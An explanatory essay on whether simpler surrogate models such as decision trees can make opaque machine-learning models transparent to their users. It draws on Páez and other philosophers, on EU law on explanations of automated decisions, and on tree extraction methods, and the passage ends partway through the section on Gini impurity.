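# Making a machine learning model transparent to its users through a simpler surrogate model

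## What it means for a model to be transparent to someone

In machine learning, a surrogate model is a simpler model built to imitate the outputs of a complex one, the target model. People build surrogates because target models are often too large to follow. For example, a hospital can sort its patients by risk with a model whose workings no doctor, patient or engineer there could describe. A small decision tree or a short list of if-then rules that gives mostly the same answers may then be the only account of the model that a patient can read. The philosopher Andrés Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), holds that such a surrogate can make the target model transparent to its users. Whether he is right depends partly on what "transparent" means, and writers on machine learning use the word in at least three senses.

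### Models, features and surrogates

A trained model is a mathematical function that turns inputs, such as facts about a patient, into an output, such as the label "high risk". Each input variable is called a feature. In a traditional program, programmers write the rules that determine every output. In machine learning, as Beisbart and Räz explain in *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022), the creators specify only how an algorithm is to arrive at its predictions from data. In supervised learning, the dominant form, the data are examples paired with the right answers, and training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called parameters, until the outputs fit those answers. Zednik concludes in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) that developers do not wholly determine how the model solves its problem, because they choose the type of model, the learning procedure and the data, but not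 the final parameter values.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital's model uses three yes/no features: whether a patient is older, smokes, and has high cholesterol. The model labels a patient "high risk" when at least two of these are true. The hospital runs it on 1,000 patients, who fall into eight groups, one for each combination of features.

| Older | Smoker | High cholesterol | Patients | Output |
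|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 300 | low risk |
| no | no | yes | 120 | low risk |
| no | yes | no | 100 | low risk |
| no | yes | yes | 60 | high risk |
| yes | no | no | 140 | low risk |
| yes | no | yes | 110 | high risk |
| yes | yes | no | 90 | high risk |
| yes | yes | yes | 80 | high risk |

There are 60 + 110 + 90 + 80 = 340 high-risk patients. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the model outputs "high risk" exactly when older + smoker + cholesterol ≥ 2. The features interact, so the effect of one depends on the values of the others. For example, smoking moves a patient from low to high risk only if exactly one of the other two features holds. Suppose also that the model is a large neural network, a function built from many layers of simple connected units, whose thousands of parameters happen to produce exactly these outputs. Nobody could work out the two-of-three rule by reading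 those parameters, and nobody at the hospital knows the rule at the outset.

Páez defines the task of building a surrogate as finding, for a target model f, a simpler model M such that M(x) ≈ f(x). For the hospital's network, one candidate is a decision tree that checks whether the patient is older and whether the patient smokes, and uses cholesterol only if those two answers differ. This tree happens to match the network on every input, but most surrogates give some wrong answers, and philosophers dispute whether a partly false model can give understanding at all. Some surrogates also aren't simple. Engineers sometimes compress a deep network into a shallower one that is still a black box. Páez calls the surrogates that lay users can follow "toy surrogate models". They work only when the features stand for things that users recognise, such as age and smoking.

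### Opacity

The most cited definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys had in mind simulations that run through too many calculations for any person or group to reproduce. Beisbart and Räz note that deep neural networks also fit the description. Humphreys later added the notion of "representational opacity" for networks. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) connects this notion with the quantities that a network constructs during training, which may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field.

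Humphreys' definition mentions a person and a time, so a model is always opaque to someone, as Zednik stresses, and never opaque in itself. The obstacle to understanding also differs from person to person. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes between technical illiteracy, which stops a nurse who has never read code, and the size of the model, which stops competent engineers as well. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, similarly holds that opacity depends both on an individual's knowledge and interests and on limits that a whole population shares.

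Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds the definition unclear about which elements are relevant and about whether knowing an element means knowing that it exists, what it does, or whether its result is correct. If the elements are large blocks of computation, a scientist may well know them all, and the simulation would not be opaque, but if they are single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart argues that letting the person's own interests decide which elements are relevant would not help, because a process would then not be opaque to anyone who did not care about it. Beisbart would instead call a method more opaque the harder it is for human beings to find out and understand why it yields its outcomes.

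Zednik keeps Humphreys' definition and ties relevance to a person's role. A bank clerk who enters loan applications has to know the format for a date of birth, while an engineer who repairs the loan model has to know the variables that mediate between its inputs and outputs. This partly answers Beisbart's worry. A hospital's network can still be opaque to a patient who has no curiosity about it, because the role of patient determines which facts matter. On this account, a model is opaque to a person who does not know everything that matters, in their role, about how its outputs come about.

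### Three uses of "transparent"

In public debate, a model is often called transparent if its owner has published the code, the parameters or the training data. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel says that opacity can come from concealment by a government or company, but can also arise when users receive information they cannot understand. Publication addresses only the concealment. Some have proposed that public authorities publish the program code behind automated decisions, but the online course Ethics of AI, in *What is transparency*, points out that most people cannot make sense of code, so it is hard to see what they would gain.

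Being able to read the code helps experts less with trained models than one might expect. Zednik observes that developers typically have access to every parameter, yet are often the first to call for further explanation. According to Beisbart and Räz, this is because the interactions between a network's units are so complex that scientists cannot easily map the network's activity onto anything they recognise in the data. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that the training process is also opaque, even to someone with full access to the learning mechanism. *Seeing without knowing* criticises the general habit of equating being able to see a system with being able to know how it works and govern it.

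*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that organisations can often make disclosures that serve accountability even when nobody can explain their algorithms. It also argues against taking an organisation's claims about technical opacity at face value, because the organisation chose the algorithm. An auditor with access to the hospital's network and records could establish that the network flags 230 of the 330 smokers without discovering the rule.

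Computer scientists more often treat transparency as a property of the model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three versions of the property:

- Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person could take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the output.
- Decomposability concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when one node of a tree picks out the patients with high blood pressure.
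- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges on a unique solution; Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

All three terms are still in use, though the meaning of the last has changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies "algorithmic transparency" to models whose mathematical path from input to output can be examined, so the term now describes the trained model rather than its training.

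The two-of-three rule is simulatable because a person can apply it by counting to two, but the network that computes it is not. Lipton warns against inferring simulatability from the type of model, since a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact network. A tree's size can mean its total number of nodes or the length of the path that a single case takes through it. In a balanced tree of 5,000 nodes, a doctor could follow one patient to a label in about a dozen steps without understanding the tree as a whole. Parts of a model that seem intuitive can also mislead. For example, the weight that a linear model gives to vaccination when it predicts flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the features include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

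Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call a model transparent if it is understandable by itself. In that sense, no surrogate could make a target model transparent, because building the surrogate doesn't change the target. But transparency in this sense also depends on people. What counts as Lipton's "reasonable time" depends on the person, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include the audience in their definition of explainability.

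For Páez, transparency is something a user achieves. Once the user has understood the functional relations that matter for his own needs, the model "has become transparent to him". Transparency in this sense is a success concept. Like "find", it applies only when an attempt succeeds. A hospital may therefore publish explanations of its model without making the model transparent to any patient.

The same tree can make the model transparent to a doctor and leave it opaque to a patient who misreads the branches. A model can also stop being transparent to someone. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, developers retrain some systems every few weeks or months. A user who understood the old version may not understand the new one. Transparency also comes in degrees. A patient may know only that smoking can raise the risk. A nurse may also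 know that no single feature suffices, and a doctor who has the whole rule can state the output for all eight groups. How much a person needs to know depends on what they have to do with the model.

Disclosing a network's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for making it transparent to its users. Users may have all the parameters and still not know the rule the network follows. They can also learn that rule from a surrogate built only from the network's inputs and outputs, while the parameters stay secret.

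Some machine learning research also treats transparency as relative to a user. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines a network as causally opaque with respect to a user A when A cannot understand the inner causal structure of its decision process. This standard is more demanding than Páez's because it requires the user to understand the inside of the model. The paper also distinguishes transparency from reliability, since a user may understand how a model connects two things that are independent in the world. Similarly, a doctor could fully understand the two-of-three rule even if it were medically unsound.

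### Functional structure and Marr's levels

Páez holds that the user has to grasp the functional structure of the target model, which consists of the main features, the interactions between them, and the transition function, which maps inputs to outputs. In the hospital's case, the features are age, smoking and cholesterol, the interaction is that each one matters only when exactly one of the others holds, and the transition function is the last column of the table.

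Páez uses a scheme from David Marr, a scientist who studied vision, to mark off what this leaves out. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), Marr held that the central nervous system needs to be described at four nearly independent levels: the nature of the computation, the algorithms that carry it out, the mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed, and the hardware. The version in general use, from Marr's 1982 book *Vision*, has three levels: computational, algorithmic and implementation. Marr illustrated them with a cash register. In the University of Edinburgh's teaching notes, *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, the computational level of this example is the theory of addition, including laws such as the one that the order of the items makes no difference. The algorithm is to add the least significant digits first and carry when the sum exceeds 9, and the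 implementation is wires and transistors. One algorithm can have many implementations; *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) mentions Python code on a laptop and a person sorting index cards by hand.

Functional structure belongs to the computational level. The hospital's network and a clerk with a checklist have the same functional structure if they give the same output for every input, however each works inside. Zednik adds that the computational level covers both what a system does and why it does it. The transition function describes what the system does. Explaining why requires looking at its environment, in this case at whether people with two of the three features really do fall ill more often.

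A surrogate at this level is of limited use to an engineer who wants to repair the network, because the engineer also needs to understand the algorithm and the implementation. Páez grants that surrogate models are inadequate for that. In neural networks the line between those two levels is blurred, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), but a surrogate describes neither of them. Creel uses "functional" differently from Páez. Her "functional transparency" is knowledge of the algorithm that a program carries out, which she likens to Marr's algorithmic level, so someone who has grasped functional structure in Páez's sense may still lack it.

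It also follows that a model can be transparent to a user in Páez's sense while remaining essentially opaque to the same user in Humphreys'. Páez accepts this, since the aim was never to break the target model down into its computational steps. A sceptic will object that "transparent" is then too strong a word, because nobody has seen inside the model. Zednik offers a defence of the word. For many of the people a model affects, he argues, making it transparent means examining the environment in which it was trained and used, not its internal workings. The dispute is partly about terminology, but it matters in practice because anyone who claims that a surrogate has made a model transparent ought to say at which level.

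Páez was once more critical of accounts that stop at inputs and outputs. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) compared a purely functional understanding of a model, which covers its purpose and how its decisions vary with its features, to trust in an oracle. The same paper recommended surrogates, although a surrogate tree also records only how outputs vary with inputs. The tree differs in scope from the methods Páez was criticising, because it covers all the inputs at once and shows how the features combine, whereas those methods probe one decision at a time.

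### One decision and the whole model

An explanation can be global, describing the model's behaviour as a whole, or local, describing one of its outputs. The two-of-three rule is a global explanation. For a patient who is older and smokes but has normal cholesterol, a local explanation might name age and smoking as the features that led to the label, or state the counterfactual that the label would have been "low risk" if the patient had not smoked.

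Many local methods work by altering the input slightly and recording how the output changes. Páez cites evidence that these methods are fragile. In one experiment, adding a constant to the input data, a routine step that does not affect a model's performance, caused many methods to attribute the output to the wrong features. Better engineering might fix this, but Páez also makes a more basic argument that would apply even to a local method that worked perfectly.

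Páez argues more fully in a 2019 paper that a person must have some grasp of a model to understand why it produced a particular output. Someone who has heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth, and has never thought further about it, knows why the earth is warming but does not understand why, because they cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity ceased or after a volcanic eruption on the scale of Krakatoa. Understanding why something happened requires the ability to answer such what-if questions, which in turn requires some knowledge of the larger system, in this case the atmosphere. Páez follows the philosopher Stephen Grimm in treating understanding-why as a local variety of objectual understanding, the understanding of a thing or system as a whole.

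The hospital's patients illustrate what goes wrong otherwise. The older smoker correctly learns that not smoking would have meant a "low risk" label, and passes the lesson on to the other smokers. The lesson is true of only 150 of the 330 smokers. Another 100 have smoking as their only feature and are already labelled low risk, while the remaining 80 have all three features and would still be labelled high risk if they stopped smoking.

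One objection is that people come to know most machines by trying things out. A user who can query the model may learn a great deal about it from single cases without ever seeing a global explanation. Páez concedes that adjusting an input and watching the effect is "a way of beginning to understand how the system works", but says that tinkering yields only generalisations with "a very weak inductive base".

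A user who can enter any combination of features into the hospital model needs only eight queries to obtain the complete transition function. A user who starts from one patient and changes one feature at a time learns much less. Suppose that patient is an older smoker with normal cholesterol, whom the model labels high risk. The label changes to low if the patient is younger or does not smoke, and stays high if the patient has high cholesterol. These four answers leave four combinations untried, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit them. The most natural guess among these rules is that the model flags older smokers and ignores cholesterol. This guess gives the wrong label to 170 patients, the 60 younger smokers and 110 older non-smokers with high cholesterol.

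Other starting points can be worse. If a user queries only around one of the 300 patients with none of the features or the 80 with all three, no single change alters the label, and the user might conclude that none of the features matters. Whichever patient they start from, they can't see the effect of more than two features. The share of combinations tested this way shrinks quickly as features are added. With 20 yes/no features there are 1,048,576 combinations, and changing one feature at a time around a single patient covers 21 of them.

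If the user knows that none of the three features ever lowers the risk, only five of the sixteen rules remain possible. But the user then already knows something about the whole model. Páez allows in a footnote that developers can collect single correlations as evidence and infer from them a hypothesis about the main features, and adds that a global explanation is a more systematic way to reach one.

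In the conclusion of the 2024 paper, Páez writes that objectual understanding should come before the use of local methods. The objection succeeds against this claim as a rule about the order of learning, which is too strong because a persistent user can build a picture of the whole model from single cases. The claim is much more plausible as an account of what understanding requires, because a user who has not formed such a picture by some means cannot say what the model will do with the next patient. Páez supports the claim by argument and cites no experiment that compares people who query a model with people who read a surrogate of it.

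Some users, like the older smoker who asks what would change a single label, do not need to know about the other seven groups, and a correct counterfactual is enough for them. But Páez cites work on loan applicants and others who want to reverse an automated decision, which found that the nearest counterfactual often does not give people a feasible course of action, mainly because it ignores causal relations in the world. Páez admits that a surrogate does not supply those relations either. The patient can use it to find out which label would follow from giving up smoking, but not whether their health would improve.

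## Deciding who must understand the model and what they must be able to do

The builder of a surrogate has to decide who will use it and for what before choosing its form. A patient who wants to avoid a "high risk" label and an engineer who has to correct the model that assigns it need different facts. Páez sets two conditions that every user must meet and two that the surrogate must meet. He leaves the amount of detail open because it depends on what the user needs.

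### Conditions on the user and on the surrogate

To understand a target model, the user must recognise its main features and identify its transition function. Páez suggests testing whether the user grasps how particular combinations of inputs affect the output. The hospital's network requires two of its three features for a "high risk" label, so a patient who can name all three but believes that smoking alone is enough has not identified its transition function.

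The user must also be able to use "folk or expert theories" to match the inputs, the outputs and the transition function to things and processes in the world. Suppose the hospital prints its tree with the features named V1, V2 and V3. A patient could work out the label for every combination of feature values and still not know that V2 is smoking, so the tree would not help the patient decide what to change.

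Páez does not say whether the theory has to be true, but a false theory can lead a user to predict the model's output wrongly. For example, a patient with all three features might believe that high cholesterol disappears once a person stops smoking. This patient could read the tree correctly and still expect a low-risk label after quitting, thinking that only one feature would remain. In fact two would remain, and the label would stay the same.

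Páez calls a surrogate a toy model only if it approximates the target model's performance to a reasonable degree and its interpretability has been tested in user studies. Even a surrogate that looks simple needs these studies. A study that tests a decision tree on doctors does not show whether patients can follow it.

Páez gives no figure for "reasonable", and a single figure would be hard to defend. The rule "older smokers are high risk" agrees with the hospital's network on 830 of 1,000 patients, but it identifies only 170 of the 340 the network labels high risk. That might be enough for a visitor who wants a rough idea of the model, but it would be useless to a manager who has to plan appointments for everyone labelled high risk. Páez holds that the users' purpose determines how complex a surrogate should be, and accepts some loss of accuracy to keep it simple.

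Páez requires the user to identify the target's transition function, but the surrogate displays a simpler one. Where the two functions differ, even a user who has learned the surrogate perfectly will be wrong about the target. So Páez must mean that the user identifies the function only approximately, and philosophers disagree over whether that is enough for understanding.

### Understanding as an ability

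"Grasp" is a metaphor, and we cannot directly observe whether a user has grasped a model. Páez starts from two philosophers' accounts of what a person grasps. For Zagzebski, understanding involves grasping how parts relate to other parts and perhaps to a whole, and a map or diagram can convey these relations as well as sentences can. For Grimm, understanding the New York subway is a kind of know-how. A person who understands it can "work" the structure to find out how its elements depend on one another, and so can say which journeys will take longer if a particular station closes.

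The philosophers Kuorikoski and Ylikoski turn this into a criterion. They hold that understanding something means being able to tell how it would have turned out under other conditions, what effect a given change would have, and how to get a different result. An older smoker with normal cholesterol, whom the hospital's network labels high risk, can use the two-of-three rule to work out all three. A younger smoker with normal cholesterol would have been labeled low risk. If next year's blood test shows high cholesterol, the patient's label will stay the same. If cholesterol stays normal, the patient can change the label by quitting smoking.

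De Regt adds that people show understanding through skill. A scientist who understands a theory can use it to build a simplified model of a phenomenon, which requires judging what to leave out. De Regt also holds that the criteria for understanding vary by discipline and period, so a doctor and a software engineer may rightly expect different things of someone who claims to understand a model.

This approach has the practical advantage of making understanding testable. Ylikoski calls understanding "a behavioral concept", meaning that we judge what is in a person's head by what the person can do. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez similarly proposes that the field of explainable AI (XAI) should call its goal "understandable AI" and measure people's understanding of a system by their success in using it.

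Using a model successfully is weaker evidence of understanding than answering what-if questions about it correctly. A clerk with a good checklist can enter every patient's data correctly, and a patient who follows a nurse's advice can get a better label, even if neither could say what would have happened otherwise. Páez counts fixing a system, profiting from it and gaming it as signs of understanding, but they don't prove it, because people can do all three by following someone else's instructions.

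A user who answers by rote is a harder case. A nurse might memorise the hospital's eight-row table without noticing the two-of-three rule. The nurse could then state the output for any patient and answer any what-if question by comparing two rows. Ylikoski would have to count this as understanding, since he accepts any basis for the ability as long as the performance is correct. A follower of Zagzebski could reply that the nurse has missed how the parts relate, in particular that the three features are interchangeable.

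With eight rows, it hardly matters who is right. With 20 yes/no features, the table would have more than a million rows, and a rote learner could know only a few of them. A tester could then use new cases to distinguish rote learners from people who understand the model. The tester would have to choose those cases carefully, because someone who always answers "low risk" will be right about two thirds of the time on a random sample of the hospital's patients.

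The opposite problem arises when a doctor understands the rule but gives wrong answers because he is tired or the question is confusing. Someone can have an ability and still fail on a particular occasion, as when a good swimmer gets a cramp. The tester can let the doctor rest, reword the question and try again. If the errors continue under good conditions, the ability account implies that the doctor does not understand the model, even if he can recite "two of three". That seems right for someone who has to apply the rule to patients. But the tester has to judge which conditions are fair, so the account still requires more guessing about what is in a person's head than Ylikoski suggests.

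Páez writes in one passage that the ability to use a system and reason about what-ifs is necessary for understanding it, and in another that this ability is the only possible evidence of understanding. Kuorikoski makes the stronger claim that understanding is the ability to draw correct what-if inferences. The nurse with the memorised table is a problem only for Kuorikoski's claim. Páez's weaker claim is enough for testing a surrogate. Users who fail fair what-if questions have not understood the model, and users who answer many new ones correctly have given good evidence that they have.

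### Six roles and their questions

Which questions a person should be able to answer depends on their dealings with the model. Páez and Zednik both use the six roles that Tomsett, Braines and colleagues set out in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018). Páez applies them to a model that classifies patients as high or low risk for type II diabetes from their medications, demographic data and recorded diagnoses. The model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, and its developers extracted a single small tree from it. The goals that Páez and Tomsett and colleagues ascribe to each role translate into questions such as these:

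| Role | What the person does | Questions about the diabetes model |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Builds, trains or maintains the model | Does the label depend on a feature that should not matter? For which patients is it often wrong? What must change inside the model to correct it? |
| Operator | Enters the inputs and receives the outputs | Which diagnoses and medications must I enter, and in what format? Which missing entry would change the label? |
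| Executor | Makes decisions informed by the outputs | Why is this patient high risk? Would lower cholesterol change the label? |
| Decision subject | Is affected by the decision | Which facts about me led to the label? Which of them can I change, and would the label then change? |
| Data subject | Has personal data in the training set | Which of my data are in it? Would withdrawing them alter the model? |
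| Examiner | Audits, tests or investigates the model | Would two patients who differ only in sex get different labels? What did the creators optimise? |

The extracted tree answers many of these questions. According to Páez, it shows that lower cholesterol combined with lower tobacco consumption makes a significant difference to the label. It also shows that age and hypothyroidism, which he treats as outside the patient's control, raise the risk when combined with factors the patient can influence. He concludes that patients benefit most from the tree, but he also says it is intended for medical professionals. Under his second condition on surrogates, someone would therefore have to test it with patients before calling it a toy model for them.

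A patient who uses the tree also has to know that its features stand for entries in a medical record. If the patient stops smoking and nobody updates the record, the label will not change.

The tree is less useful to people in the other roles. Creators can use it to diagnose faults in the forest but need other tools to repair them. An examiner can see a suspicious split in the tree but not the measure that the creators optimised, and the absence of a split on sex does not prove that the forest ignores sex. The data subject's questions are about the training data, which a tree does not display. Tomsett and colleagues point out that the effect of withdrawing data depends on the type of model. A neural network stays the same until its creators retrain it, whereas a nearest-neighbour model, which labels each new case by comparing it with stored ones, changes as soon as the data are removed.

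Zednik sorts the roles by the type of question they ask. Operators mostly ask what the model does. Executors, examiners, decision subjects and data subjects ask why it does so, which requires them to connect its variables with things in the world. In his example, a bank employee has to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk of default. Creators ask how the model computes its outputs and where in the hardware it does so. This division seems to conflict with Páez's first condition, that every user must know what the model does. A patient probably doesn't need to know the whole transition function, but anyone trying to work out how to change a label needs to know the part of the function around their own case.

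Roles can also be hard to assign. In a medical scenario, Tomsett and colleagues could not agree on who the executor was. The doctor chooses treatment options based on the model's output and is responsible for them, but the patient, or a parent or guardian, makes the final decision. A patient who is the executor needs to know when to distrust the label as well as how to change it.

Users' goals can also conflict. A lender may not want loan applicants to understand its model, because they could then game it. A builder who treats "the users" as a single group may overlook that helping one user can harm another.

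*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based schemes for being too coarse and for conflating what people know with what they need. Such schemes tend to give creators the tools for examining individual cases because they assume creators are experts, yet an auditor with less expertise might want the same detail. They also treat roles as fairly static. The criticism applies to Páez and Zednik, who both set aside differences in background knowledge between people in the same role. A builder can use the table to identify which questions a surrogate must help to answer, but not to decide which words, diagrams or level of numeracy will suit a particular patient.

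### What European law requires

The decision subject's questions also have legal backing in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that make certain automated decisions about people to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Article 12 requires this information to be intelligible and in plain language. These duties apply at least to decisions covered by Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. They may therefore not apply to a doctor who weighs a risk label against other evidence. The GDPR's term "data subject" means anyone whose personal data an organisation processes, which includes the people whom Tomsett and colleagues call decision subjects.

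The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the phrase about logic in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how her score was produced.

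CK later asked a court in Vienna to enforce that decision, and the court appointed an expert to say what the company had to provide. The expert listed CK's data, the formula behind the score, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also said the company had to supply a list of scores, calculated by the same rule, from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

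The expert mostly demanded disclosure, whereas the CJEU made understanding the standard. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used, and handing over an algorithm is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, which would answer the kind of what-if question Kuorikoski and Ylikoski have in mind. If the company believes the information contains a trade secret, an authority or court must balance the competing interests, as MLex reported in *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

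A surrogate could help a company meet this standard, because it can convey the main factors and their effects without a long formula. But a surrogate tree does not describe the procedure "actually applied" to CK if it gives her a different result from the company's model, or reaches the same result through a factor that the model does not use.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds two provisions on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to design these systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions. Article 86 gives people adversely affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU notes in *EU AI Act Article 86* that this right,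 unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, also covers decisions that a human makes based on the output.

Article 13 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under the product safety laws listed in Annex I. Article 86 was not postponed, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the general date in Holistic AI's text of the amended *Article 113*.

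People may find Article 86 hard to use before December 2027. It covers only systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among the postponed provisions, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when those rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

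The same diabetes model could fall under different rules depending on its use. In a clinic it would probably count as a medical device, so Article 13 would apply from August 2028 and Article 86 would not apply. If an insurer used it to price health insurance, it would come under Annex III, and both articles would be relevant.

The GDPR's articles on access require disclosure, and its Article 12 requires that people be able to understand what is disclosed. The AI Act requires instructions for deployers and explanations for affected people. But none of these provisions requires anyone to check that people have understood. Under the Act's article on AI literacy, as amended in 2026, organisations need not even guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A company can thus comply with the law by providing an explanation that people could understand, but on Páez's view the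 model becomes transparent only to people who actually understand the explanation.

### Features without plain names

A surrogate suits the diabetes model because doctors, and to some extent patients, already know the names of its inputs. An image classifier's inputs are the brightness values of pixels. A tree that splits on whether pixel 3,071 is brighter than 0.4 might imitate the classifier well, and its readers might even learn to predict the output. But they would fail Páez's second condition because they could not match the split to anything in the world.

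One remedy is to highlight the pixels that contributed most to an output. Zednik thinks that such heatmaps can show why a network gave its answer if the highlighted pixels together look like something recognisable, such as a handwritten 2. He gives the example, probably apocryphal, of a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones by the weather, because the photographs of friendly tanks were all taken on sunny days. A heatmap would have highlighted the clouds. But a heatmap covers only one image, and it shows which pixels mattered but not what about them mattered. Páez cites the criticism that in heatmaps for pneumonia on chest X-rays, even the hottest region contains both useful and useless information, and doctors may read their own expectations into it.

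Another remedy is to look inside the network for units that respond to things people can name. Zednik describes how Bau and colleagues found groups of units that responded to trees in networks that generate pictures of churches. When they switched these units off, the trees disappeared from the pictures while the overall quality remained. If researchers can find such units in a classifier, a builder could use "contains a tree" as a feature of a surrogate in place of thousands of pixels. The surrogate would then also depend on those units, and the label "contains a tree" would mislead users whenever the units also respond to something else.

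When no small group of units corresponds to a named thing, researchers can propose a quantity and train a second network to test whether the first one represents it. Hupkes and colleagues did this with networks that evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right. After reading the 3, a network that works out the innermost bracket first should hold the value −1, while one that keeps a running total should hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. The results fitted the running total better. The method can only confirm or reject quantities that somebody has thought of. Models often learn patterns that people cannot easily recognise or label, and a surrogate in plain words will leave those out.

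Users of a language model know the words in its input, but a word's effect depends on the rest of the text, and there is no fixed list of features on which a tree could split. The builder can define features, such as whether a loan application mentions a missed payment, or treat whole sentences as features. The surrogate then cannot use anything in the text that the chosen features do not capture.

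Researchers who cannot inspect a commercial language model often study an open one in its place, that is, a model whose parameters are public. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested when this is justified. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, partly on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. For each question x they computed the log-odds of a model's answer,

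ℓ(x) = log P(yes) − log P(no).

They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change in ℓ to measure how much the answer depended on each sentence. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, ℓ is log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. If removing a sentence brings both probabilities to 0.5, ℓ falls to 0, so that sentence contributed 1.39. Two models can both have an ℓ of 1.39 but depend on different sentences.

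For each pair of models, Chlenski and colleagues calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's values explained by a straight-line fit to the other's. The median was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the contributions of sentences. When they removed single words instead of sentences, the median for contributions fell to 0.168. Models with similar answers often differed in which parts of the text supported those answers. The open models also had very similar attention patterns, which record how strongly a model links each word to the others, but these patterns predicted almost nothing about which sentences mattered.

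Part of the gap comes from pooling the questions in the comparison. Two models that are usually right will both have high log-odds on the questions whose answer is "yes" and low log-odds on the rest, which raises their agreement. The gap nearly vanished among questions with the same correct answer, and it reversed where both models answered correctly. The closed models, such as GPT-4o, are also well behind the current ones. The GPT-5 and Claude families were left out because users cannot get the probabilities that the method needs.

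An open model can still be a good guide in some cases. When a single sentence strongly supported the answer of Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, Qwen identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for a simple method based on shared words. On the remaining questions, Qwen identified it 47% of the time. Chlenski and colleagues advise researchers to test agreement at the level of the claim they want to make. For a claim about which sentences matter, this means comparing the sentences that influence each model rather than the models' answers.

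An open language model used as a surrogate has billions of parameters, so it is as unreadable to a loan applicant as the closed model it stands in for. To make either model transparent to the applicant, somebody would still have to express its behaviour in terms the applicant recognises, such as a missed payment.

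## Extracting a decision tree from the target model

When a model's features have plain names, as in the hospital's network and the diabetes model, the builder can then extract a surrogate. Decision trees suit both models because, as Páez notes, they can represent features that interact. A tree starts at its root with a question about one feature. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds a label.

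To extract a tree, the builder chooses inputs, labels them with the target model, grows a tree from the labelled cases, limits its size and then reads it.

### Inputs and labels

The training labels have to come from the target model, not from what later happened to the patients. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) calls this "oracle coaching": a simpler model learns from the answers of an accurate but opaque model, the oracle. Suppose that the network labels all 60 of the hospital's younger smokers with high cholesterol high risk, but only 5 of them ever fall ill. A tree trained on illnesses would label this group low risk. It might predict their health better, but it would mislead users about how the network classifies them.

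The builder can also get as many labels as they like from the model. The hospital may wait years to learn whether a patient falls ill, but the network can immediately label any combination of features, including combinations that no patient has. The extra cases help because trees overfit easily, learning chance patterns in a small sample.

The simplest inputs to use are the ones the target model was trained on. The hospital's 1,000 patients are enough because they cover all eight combinations. For a model with hundreds of features, the builder usually has to make up more cases and decide which ones are realistic.

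### Greedy splitting

Most tree-growing algorithms are greedy: they choose the split that helps most at the moment and never revise it. The standard one, CART (short for "classification and regression trees"), looks for splits that make the groups purer. It commonly measures this by the Gini impurity,

G = 1 − Σ pₖ²,

where pₖ is the share of cases in a group that have label k. G is the probability that two cases drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different labels. It is 0 if all the labels are the same and, with two labels, reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the group is evenly divided.

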